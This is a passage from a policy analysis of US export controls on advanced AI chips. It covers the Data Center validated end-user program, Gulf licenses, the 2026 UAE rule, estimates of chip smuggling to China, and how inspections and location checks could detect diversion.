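The first version may have been too short-lived, since BIS replaced it after 103 days. The committee had 30 days to decide on a complete application, so a company that needed a decision under the original terms had at most 73 days to write its application, get its government to talk to the U.S. government, and have the file circulated to all four departments.

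BIS created the factory program on 19 June 2007 and published the first five approvals on 19 October, 122 days later, all for companies the committee already knew. BIS would have had to work faster than that to list a single data center under the October 2024 terms, while reviewing a longer application, often from a less familiar company.

The first version's short life cannot explain what happened over the next 22 months. Companies could apply to become a Universal or National VEU from January 2025, but they first had to plan for the new security standards. A company such as Khor Cloud also needed its government to reach an arrangement with the US government. After 120 days, on 13 May 2025, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

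Few companies would pay for a FedRAMP High assessment to enter a program that its administrator had promised to replace. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies waiting for the new scheme had by then waited fourteen months. The change of administration is therefore the best explanation for the period after May 2025.

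The host government's assurance probably added to the delay. The United States and the Emirates did not conclude their technology agreement until May 2025, four months after the first version ended. There is no evidence that any government refused to give an assurance. But a government that had to negotiate with the United States anyway could ask directly for chips for several companies at once, as the Emirates did.

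Companies may also have disliked giving the US government their customer lists. Cloud providers treat their customers' identities as commercially sensitive, and some customers would object to being named to a foreign government. This explanation fits the October 2024 terms, which required a customer list from every applicant. It fits 2025 less well, because BIS required the list only from applicants for National VEU status. Amazon or Microsoft could have sought Universal VEU status without providing a customer list, but neither appeared on the list of validated end users.

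The requirement that the committee vote unanimously is an even weaker explanation. The committee made five approvals in four months under the same rule in 2007, and BIS rewrote the Korean chipmakers' authorizations under it in 2023. The rule mattered more if the departments disagreed about the Gulf, where officials were still working out a strategy in May 2024. But then the underlying problem was the disagreement, and a different voting rule would only have changed which departments prevailed.

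Finally, large companies could seek a license instead. In December 2024, while the original Data Center VEU was still open, Axios reported that the US government had licensed AI chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the Emirates. The license reportedly required Microsoft to keep out people who worked for organizations based in China or on the Entity List. Two months earlier, BIS had given very similar conditions as examples of what it might include in a validated end user's approval letter. Microsoft thus obtained its chips on comparable access terms, without being publicly listed or being the first company to test a new program.

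This matters most for the kind of company BIS seems to have had in mind. Operators large enough to justify the application could usually get officials' attention for a license. Smaller operators had more to gain from a standing approval, but less money for lawyers and less influence with their own governments.

### The licenses for Gulf projects

Governments and companies disclosed only some of the Gulf licenses, so the public figures are a minimum. Microsoft, which gave the clearest account, said in November 2025 that it had accumulated chips equivalent to 21,500 A100s in the Emirates under licenses from the Biden administration. The Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, as Nvidia's much newer GB300s. For comparison, Khor Cloud's 5,000 H100s would equal about 15,800 A100s by TPP.

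The first big licenses for Gulf companies followed in November 2025. The Commerce Department announced that G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both approvals were conditional on security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in detail.

In a statement carried by AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said it would run the chips under its "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance framework that it said had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. G42 had in effect agreed to security rules for its data centers in exchange for American chips. The Data Center VEU was based on the same exchange, but here the government negotiated the rules with one company and attached them to a license with a maximum quantity.

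The licenses were also part of a wider bargain. Reuters had reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. After the November approval, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the Emirates. The End-User Review Committee's criteria had no obvious place for such a promise. The committee can ask for better locks or customer records at a site, but investment in the United States does not make a data center in Abu Dhabi more secure.

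Licensing let the US government set the number of chips, as it did for G42 and Humain, and reconsider its policy with each new application. A listed data center would not automatically have faced either control. For the companies, licensing meant delay and uncertainty. The November license covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that would have been for G42 if the reported total of 500,000 a year had been a firm entitlement.

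Public figures for 2026 are scarcer. In a July rule, BIS said that it intended to "favorably review" license applications for semiconductors and servers involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but it gave no quantity. The rule did not benefit Saudi Arabia, which is still in Country Group D:4, so Humain and other Saudi buyers still depend on licenses.

### The July 2026 rule for the Emirates

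On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of group D:4 and into A:5, a group of close partners. The Federal Register published the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), four days later (91 FR 43034). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) calls the change one of the most significant expansions of licensing flexibility for a Middle Eastern partner in recent years.

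On its own, the move would have ended the license requirement for AI chips throughout the Emirates, because BIS had exempted A:5 countries since 2023. BIS prevented this by writing the requirement back into the regulations specifically for the Emirates. As Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains, the country left D:4 but kept the license requirement that had come with it. BIS then exempted recipients on a new list, which appears in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*. (The application requirements for validated end users are also in a Supplement No. 8, but to part 748.)

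The UAE list has three parts:

- Government agencies of the Emirates, including the defense ministry and the armed forces. State-owned corporations do not qualify, and neither do an agency's contractors or grantees.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which runs data centers and cloud services. They were the only commercial Emirati companies that BIS had approved when Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* described the rule.
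- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

A supplier can ship servers to Core42 without a license after checking that the company and every end user of the servers are on the list. It must still follow the restrictions on uses and users in part 744 of the EAR, because BIS stated that being on the list does not override them.

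Besides receiving chips, the American companies can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission for many sensitive goods. BIS says this will let them import security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras for their data centers. G42 and Core42 can receive only the chips and related computing items.

Their approval also expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS announces otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two companies will have to apply if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by that date, but it did not explain what this means. G42 could move its headquarters to the United States, put its assets in an American corporation, or sell a majority of its shares to American investors, and those steps would have very different effects on who controls the data centers.

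The list itself also omits the condition and gives only the expiry date. Read literally, it ends the approval on 6 April, even if both companies have become American by then, unless BIS publishes a notice. Officials therefore have the final say on whether the companies have done enough.

### How another company joins the UAE list

Khor Cloud is not on the list, so its suppliers still need licenses. It can ask BIS to add it. The request begins with a letter seeking an advisory opinion, as an application for validated status does, but the two procedures have little in common after that.

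The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days of receiving the request, consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS must tell the company the result within five days of the decision and, if the decision is favorable, start adding the company to the list. The Defense and Energy departments have no formal role.

Khor Cloud would have to disclose much less. The general rules for advisory opinions call for available information about the parties and the proposed use, the model and control numbers of the goods, and technical literature. For the UAE list, BIS did not also require a customer list, a security plan or an account of Chinese suppliers. Officials could ask for them, and BIS says it will consider applicants' "compliance capabilities and track record", at least for the Strategic Trade Authorization. But Khor Cloud could submit a complete request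 without mentioning its software customer in Dubai or that customer's shareholder in Shenzhen.

If the Secretary approved Khor Cloud, the company could probably put chips in both its own building and its leased hall in Fujairah. BIS marked the address column for G42 and Core42 "reserved" instead of listing addresses, and explained that the column only helps suppliers identify a company. The accompanying note allows deliveries to any of a company's Emirati addresses, but it refers only to goods sent under the Strategic Trade Authorization, which neither company can use. Still, BIS approved the companies without restricting the chips to particular sites, whereas the Data Center VEU had approved individual buildings.

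The table compares the October 2024 version of the Data Center VEU with the UAE list as it stood on 26 August 2026.

| | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | UAE list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by unanimous vote | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser |
| Deadline | 30 days from circulation of a complete application, with pauses for questions | 30 days from receipt of the request |
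| What an applicant discloses | Owners, customers, computing needs, network, security, staff access and suppliers | Parties, proposed use and technical details of the goods, unless officials ask for more |
| What the approval covers | Listed addresses in one country | The company in the Emirates, and subsidiaries of the American companies |
| Security conditions | Set in a confidential letter, tailored to the site | None in the list |
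| Reports | Every six months, from the data center and from reexporters | None in the list |
| Inspection | Written consent to on-site reviews | No specific consent, though BIS has an export control officer in the country |
| Maximum quantity | None, unless the letter set one | None |
| Expiry | None | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42, none for the others |
| Known approvals of data center operators | None | Ten companies |

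The chips are still subject to some controls, despite the phrase "None in the list." Suppliers have to keep records, shipments from the United States normally involve a customs filing, and BIS can investigate suspected violations. The two governments may also have agreed on security measures in their May 2025 framework, and BIS says the rule is consistent with that framework. But the list does not state any such measures or make a company's approval depend on them.

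### The case for the change

BIS justified the rule mainly by the United States' relationship with the United Arab Emirates. It cited the Emirates' status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, their help during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, and Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. These reasons for favoring an ally are not evidence that a particular data center is secure.

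BIS also cited enforcement, describing the Emirates as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and saying that the BIS officer there works closely with local authorities against smuggling networks. If that cooperation is good, it can partly substitute for a site's application and reports, and it covers warehouses and freight companies that a data center's paperwork might miss. BIS gave no figures on inspections or seizures that could be used to check the claim.

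The argument is strongest for the eight American companies. Unlike Khor Cloud, Microsoft and Google have enormous assets in the United States from which the government could collect a fine, and prosecutors and Congress can reach their executives. The companies also had experience with export licenses before the rule. A detailed application for each of their buildings would have given officials a good deal of information that they could obtain in other ways.

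The savings in paperwork are a much weaker reason. BIS expected about 50 fewer license applications a year across all the goods the rule affects, saving 25 hours and $950. It also expected more paperwork from greater use of license exceptions, at an average of 1.5 hours per submission, three times its estimate for a license application. The main benefit to companies is not having to wait, since a data center sitting idle without chips can lose more than $950 in a few minutes.

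The UAE list also has the advantage of having been used. The Data Center VEU had better safeguards on paper, but they never covered any chips. GovConExec's *US Includes Data Centers in Preapproval Program to Boost AI Development* reports that when the program launched in 2024, Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised that it would "rigorously vet applicants". No data center was ever approved under the program, and the chips went to the Gulf outside it.

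### The case against it

Because the data center VEU went unused, it is the wrong baseline for judging the UAE list. Before July 2026, G42 and Microsoft received chips under licenses with conditions, and G42's also had a maximum quantity. The UAE list replaced those licenses and removed the government's chance to set a quantity and attach new conditions to each approval.

This could also put identical chips under different rules. If G42 received 10,000 GB300s under its 2025 license and another 10,000 after July 2026, the license conditions would presumably still apply to the first group. BIS attached no comparable conditions to the second group through the list, so unless a separate agreement adds some, G42's duty to guard and report on those chips would rest on its own policies and the general export rules. A company might well choose to treat all 20,000 the same way because running two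 systems is inconvenient.

G42 is the hardest case. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting the company because of its links to Chinese technology firms. G42 denied wrongdoing and later said it had sold its Chinese investments. Commerce approved its large license after nearly two years of American scrutiny, so officials presumably knew the company well by July 2026. But what they learned is not public, and BIS did not explain in the rule how it had resolved the earlier concerns.

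The expiry date only partly limits the risk. It gives Washington leverage over G42 until April 2027, much as the annual licenses do over the Korean chipmakers. But the Korean licenses limit quantities, whereas G42 can import as many chips as it can buy during its 270 days, and the deadline would give it a reason to order early. If the authorization expired, new license-free deliveries would stop, but the chips already installed would remain.

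The new procedure also takes away the votes that the Defense and Energy departments had on the End-User Review Committee. The Secretary of Commerce can still ask both departments for advice, but can overrule them. Supporters could reply that the national security adviser's job is to represent the whole government's security interests, and that one named official is easier to hold responsible than a committee. But the Commerce Secretary also promotes American exports, and current diplomatic concerns can more easily influence a decision made by three senior political appointees.

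More generally, decisions about AI chips seem to have moved to higher levels of government. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export control system, but other parts of the government evidently set its most important terms for AI chips. When the bureau released its remote-access rule in November 2026, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

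A list of favored companies is also unfair to those left off it. G42 can order servers immediately, while a competitor such as Khor Cloud has to apply for a license or persuade a cabinet secretary. BIS published no standard that would guarantee Khor Cloud a place on the list if it qualified. The Data Center VEU's requirements were vague in places, but companies could at least learn from them what officials wanted to know.

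The November 2026 rule addressed part of the criticism. BIS put the rule's license requirement for chips used to serve Chinese companies remotely in a new section of part 744, section 744.24, so it also applies to shipments to companies on the UAE list. G42 and the eight American companies should therefore need a license in the Emirates if their data centers provide more computing power to Chinese companies than the rule allows. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no change to the UAE list itself.

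On balance, the change is easier to defend for the American companies than for G42. BIS could have kept most of the benefit by listing G42 with a maximum quantity, a stock report every six months and written consent to inspections. It had already drafted the reporting and inspection terms for the Data Center VEU, and none of them would have required a new license for each shipment. BIS could add them if G42 and Core42 have to apply again in April 2027.

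## Whether vetting a site prevents physical diversion

No data center received chips under the Data Center VEU, so approved sites have no track record to examine. Tracing a hypothetical chip from the supplier to the scrap dealer can still show how someone could have diverted it at each stage despite the program's terms. Smuggling cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which weaknesses people exploit.

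### From the supplier to the scrap dealer

Before delivery, the main protection was the vetting itself, since a buyer with no data center would have struggled to complete the application. But the committee vetted only recipients, not the supplier or the freight company. BIS added detailed transport security rules in January 2025 but never enforced them.

Trusting the supplier looks riskier now than in 2024. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. Super Micro, an American manufacturer, made the servers, and one defendant was a co-founder and board member, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. An official who compares a supplier's delivery reports with a data center's inventory assumes that at least the supplier or the data center is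 honest, which is not always safe to assume if the allegations are true.

When chips arrived, a data center such as Khor Cloud would have recorded the date and who took delivery, but BIS might not have seen the record for six months, and it did not ask for serial numbers. A site visit at this stage would help, but only for as long as the servers stayed there. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, meant for a Chinese appliance maker, was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing power, still counts all 2,400 among the chips allegedly smuggled into China.

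Once a data center was operating, BIS relied on the half-yearly stock reports and on visits. The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be to establish how many chips a company has, even with the manufacturer's help. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

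Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Outsiders still can't tell whether 50,000 chips went to China or sat in boxes. This uncertainty would have mattered less under the VEU terms, because keeping chips in an unapproved warehouse would have been a violation regardless of their destination, and an inspector would not have had to prove that they had reached China.

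The terms were weakest for chips at the end of their working life. Khor Cloud needed permission to sell or export old accelerators, but it did not have to tell BIS when it retired them or prove it had destroyed them. Old chips are still worth smuggling. A 2025 American case involved 400 A100s, a model released in 2020. A data center may replace thousands of chips at once, and an operator that is closing down has little reason to fear losing its authorization.

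In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) draft a rule that would partly close this gap. The owner would have to tell BIS whenever more than 100 controlled AI servers or similar items abroad changed location or ownership within three months. The report, due by the end of the following month, would give each item's serial number and new owner. A dishonest owner could ignore the rule, but failing to report would itself be a violation, and an inspector could check any report that was filed against the racks.

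### How many chips reached China

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found about 70 Chinese sellers openly advertising controlled Nvidia chips, and the model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year. The model repeats this calculation many times with random values and adds a smaller chance that cloud companies were also diverting chips. Grunewald and Fist provide a rough check. They found 132 listings on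 Chinese shopping sites, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026, covering the period through the end of 2025. It measured the chips in H100-equivalents, so one newer, faster chip counts as more than one H100. It estimated the total in two ways.

From the export side, Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left for China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted the allegations. For example, it assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, since the indictment specifically traces only $510 million of them there. Finally, it adjusted for undetected smuggling, guessing that about 25 percent is detected. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with more than 1.1 million if the allegations had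 not been discounted.

Epoch also made an estimate from the Chinese side, using the CNAS method of counting sellers, and got about 700,000. It combined this with its export-side estimate, giving more weight to the export side.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Grunewald and Fist, as Epoch AI converts it | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Zakaria, of the newsletter ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
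| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

*All figures are in H100-equivalents.*

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and half of Epoch's method uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers, so an error in the CNAS work would affect all three. Epoch's detection rate is also a guess, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Still, the low end of Epoch's range equals the computing power of 58 data centers the size of Khor Cloud, so it is hard to conclude from the evidence that smuggling was a minor problem.

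A later allegation could raise estimates of chip smuggling. According to Grunewald, two people who know Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, told the news site The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China through Chinese companies. That is about half of Epoch's median estimate of chips smuggled through 2025. Epoch's total may already include some of these chips, and it is unclear how many passed through Megaspeed.

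### Who received them

BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025, but these covered goods ranging from firearms to aircraft parts, so the total is a poor guide to AI chip cases. The main chip cases are few, and most are unresolved. The quantities below are Epoch AI's estimates for each case.

| Case | Legal step | Kind of recipient | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---:|
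| Hao Global | Guilty plea in the United States, 2025 | Small trading company | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | US charges, 2025 | Small trading company | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | US charges, 2025 | Front company with a real estate name | 126 |
| Li Ming | Fraud charge in Singapore, 2025 | Individual buyer, not a known data center operator | 5,600 |
| Aperia | Singapore charge against its chief executive, who pleaded not guilty | Cloud company | 10,000 |
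| Super Micro | US charges against three people, March 2026 | Intermediary in Southeast Asia | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | US criminal investigation, November 2026 | Cloud company | 111,000 |

Fortune (2026) reported in May that American prosecutors had until June to decide whether to formally charge three other people, named English, Kelly and Zheng.

The only case on this list that ended in an admission of guilt, Hao Global's, involved less than 1 percent of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations, so proven cases alone provide very little evidence.

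Most of the recipients could not have become validated end users. A real estate company without a server hall has no site to put on an application. The intermediary in the Super Micro case probably could not have qualified either, since prosecutors say it could neither store nor use the quantity it bought. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, the intermediary was OBON, a firm in Bangkok. The servers it bought would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A reviewer who asked for the address and the power supply would have found the problem quickly.

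Aperia and Megaspeed, by contrast, had real cloud businesses. Together they account for about 43 percent of the computing power in Epoch's list, but that share depends almost entirely on Megaspeed's 50,000 disputed chips. If Nvidia did find all of those chips, Aperia accounts for about 6 percent of what remains. The known cases therefore don't settle whether data centers were a major or minor source of leaks.

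The committee probably would not have approved Megaspeed. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the company's directors were based in China. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. BIS did not ask applicants about debts until the January 2025 version of the application, but its October 2024 questions about owners and customers should have been enough to raise doubts.

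Nvidia, however, had publicly approved both companies by making them official Cloud Partners. This shows the risk of relying on approved status, but it is not a close test of the VEU program, because Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells to a partner, while the committee included departments that had no sales at stake.

Officials eventually inspected Megaspeed. The US government had been investigating the company since 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and later interviewed Alice Huang, who was still Megaspeed's chief executive, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) dates the inspection in Singapore to June 2025 and adds that local police took part. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. By then,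 the company had been importing chips for about two years, so a review before the first delivery would have been far more useful.

But the Data Center VEU, which covered the Gulf, was not available in Southeast Asia, where these companies operated and where the largest leaks allegedly occurred. In October 2024, BIS did not require a license to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so no data center there could apply.

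### Why a clean record would prove little

Even if BIS had approved 20 data centers and none had ever lost a chip, the vetting might not have prevented any diversion. For example, 100 companies might want AI chips, of which 20 are established operators that would never smuggle and eight of the other 80 are smugglers. If only the established operators apply, the approved group will have no smugglers and the rest will have 10 percent, even if the committee approves every application without reading it.

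Companies that choose to apply for vetting differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of vetting from those existing differences. This selection problem would have been severe for the Data Center VEU, which was voluntary, expensive to apply for and open about its inspections. The shell companies in the smuggling cases would have bought their chips elsewhere instead of applying.

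Vetting can help prevent diversion by keeping smugglers out of the approved group, provided they have no other way to get chips. In the Gulf, a company that avoided the committee still needed a license, so someone would have reviewed its order. In Malaysia before November 2026, a company could generally buy chips without committee approval or a license.

Validated status could also attract companies that divert chips. Grunewald and Fist describe a cloud company that buys directly from manufacturers, uses some of its chips for a normal business and ships the rest to China. In their model, such a company buys between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and diverts at least 40 percent of them. It would have reason to apply, because validated status would spare it a review of each order, and it would have a real building to show inspectors. Grunewald and Fist gave a 20 percent chance that this was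 happening on a large scale in 2024, alongside sales through small buyers, but the allegations against Aperia and Megaspeed make it look more likely.

The known cases may also understate the problem. Sellers in China have to advertise, so reporters can find them. A data center that sent chips straight to one Chinese customer would leave fewer traces. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through middlemen whom reporters could detect, with a range of 57 to 96 percent.

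A better test would compare approved companies with similar ones that BIS narrowly refused, or compare unannounced stock counts at approved sites with counts at similar sites that bought under ordinary licenses. BIS could have run either test with enough applicants, but outsiders could not, because BIS doesn't publish refusals or results for individual sites.

### How much inspectors can check

In an end-use check, US officials visit a buyer to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 54 before officials decided on a license and 1,786 after delivery. The checks covered every kind of product that BIS controls, not just AI chips.

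Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists eleven such positions, plus an analyst in Canada. The findings of a bill reproduced by congress.wiki also give eleven for 2025 and note that dozens of countries had no assigned officer. But an article on the legal news site Mondaq says the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the number from 25 to more than 65. The figures may come from different dates or count different posts. The 2025 total is about 147 checks per officer if there were eleven officers, or roughly three a week, and about 65 per officer if there were 25.

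A site visit is useful only if someone follows up on it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had approved on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. It found 99 still open in the agency's system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In 13 cases, staff had not put companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list, and BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations. These failures occurred inside BIS's office, whereas the GAO's concern in 2008 was about getting inspectors into Chinese factories.

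The audit also found that in fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 10,000. The rate for sensitive exports was probably higher, because most of the 1.8 million were presumably not sensitive and officials choose the shipments that worry them most.

A small VEU program would have been much easier to inspect. Visiting ten data centers twice a year would have taken 20 visits, about 1 percent of the 2025 total, and BIS probably had enough officers for that. Counting thousands of identical boards inside working machines would have been harder.

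An inspector doesn't have to count them all. Suppose that 2 percent of Khor Cloud's 5,000 accelerators are missing, which is 100 chips. The inspector picks serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 98 percent chance of being present, so the chance of finding at least one gap in 50 picks is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. With 150 picks, it is about 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, the sample needed for 95 percent confidence is three divided by the share missing: 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150. Smaller losses are much harder to find. If only one server with eight accelerators has gone, a sample of 150 would reveal it only about 21 percent of the time.

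How the inspector draws the sample also matters. Chips usually leave in whole servers, so checking all 56 accelerators in seven servers is a much weaker test than checking 56 accelerators scattered across the building. If 2 percent of the servers were missing, seven random picks would include a missing one only 13 percent of the time. Choosing 50 servers and confirming one chip in each would be better.

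The calculation depends on a reliable list of serial numbers. If Khor Cloud supplied the list, it could leave out the chips it had sold, and every chip the inspector picked would be present. The list should therefore come from the manufacturer or the supplier. The inspector must also choose which chips to check during the visit, and check Abu Dhabi and Fujairah on the same day, or staff could move servers from one site to the other. A missing chip calls for investigation but doesn't prove diversion, since it may be at a repair shop.

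With these precautions, a few hours of sampling could almost certainly detect a loss on the scale alleged at Megaspeed. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, checking ten at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 99 percent of the time. BIS therefore did not need many inspectors to detect large thefts from a data center, but it did need serial numbers, a right to enter at short notice, and someone to act on the result.

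### Checking where each chip is

Officials could check a chip's location remotely instead of inspecting a building. Grunewald and Fist recommend software for this. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometers of cable away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server in the Emirates.

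A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network congestion also causes delays. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply at all, and someone would still have to find out why. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. Location checks would mainly help inspectors choose which places to visit, rather than replace the visits.

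Their big advantage over site vetting is that they could apply to every new chip, including those sold to a shell company that the committee would never review. They would also work after resale, where the VEU terms were weakest. They would not help with chips already in use unless Nvidia could add the feature through a software update.

The Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress in May 2025, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose the mechanism, and either location signals or "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would qualify. The bill could therefore lead to tracking for each chip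 or to inspections much like those in the VEU program.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that periodic inspections don't have to be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The objection is sound and applies equally to the VEU program's periodic reviews. She also thinks a year is too long to wait. Chips exported in the meantime would lack the mechanism, and Epoch AI estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025 alone.

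The chip industry's trade association and a cosponsor of the bill disagree about whether location tracking is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, the cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Foster is backing the bill and the association's members would have to pay for the changes.

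As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, and lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support on 3 December for a group of chip measures that committee members want in the defense bill. His support makes some new chip restrictions more likely, but the Chip Security Act may not be among them.

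### Requiring a license for a whole country

BIS took another approach with its November 2026 license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says present an unacceptable risk of diversion. BIS also warned that it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls.

Unlike the VEU program, this requirement is mandatory. A shell company in Bangkok can no longer legally receive H100s without an application, which gives officials a reason to ask where the servers will go. The OBON order might well have failed at that stage.

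BIS's choice of countries is easier to defend for some than for others. The alleged diversions in the Super Micro, Aperia and Megaspeed cases ran through Southeast Asia, with companies or data centers in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia, and none of the cases involved Brazil. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence and did not explain why new licenses would work better than stronger enforcement of the existing rules. BIS may have intelligence it can't publish, but outsiders can't judge its selection.

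Smugglers can also move their operations to other countries. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent nearly 9,000 AI chips to Russia within six months, and India is not on the new list. Some routes also bypass neighboring countries. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organization that investigates illicit trade, studied Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data and identified direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions as one likely source of restricted Nvidia chips.

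Licensing also depends on how well BIS reviews each application. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. It made 54 pre-license visits in fiscal year 2025, or fewer than two for every 1,000 applications. Most decisions must therefore rely on documents, which a competent front company can prepare. The November rule will add to the workload just as officials need more time to review unfamiliar buyers in Southeast Asia.

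Site vetting could have helped most by freeing officials to spend their time on buyers they knew nothing about. If they had already examined the large, well-run data centers in Malaysia, they could have let routine deliveries to those sites go ahead. Vetting would then have reduced smuggling indirectly, even if the approved companies would never have diverted a chip.

BIS instead used the location of a company's headquarters to decide who was exempt from the license requirement. US-based companies are exempt if they meet the reporting conditions, while a Malaysian operator that has guards, keeps serial-number records and admits inspectors still needs a license. Headquarters are quick to check, but small companies in the United States were behind the Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford cases, so a US address is a weak safeguard unless someone also checks where the chips are.

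## Whether vetting a site prevents remote access by Chinese companies

A data center operator can account for every server and still rent most of them remotely to a company in Beijing. Before 19 November 2026, the United States had no general rule against this. The Data Center VEU could limit such rentals only through promises made by approved operators, and BIS approved no operators. The best-documented rentals took place in countries where the program did not apply.

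### Why renting computing power was not an export

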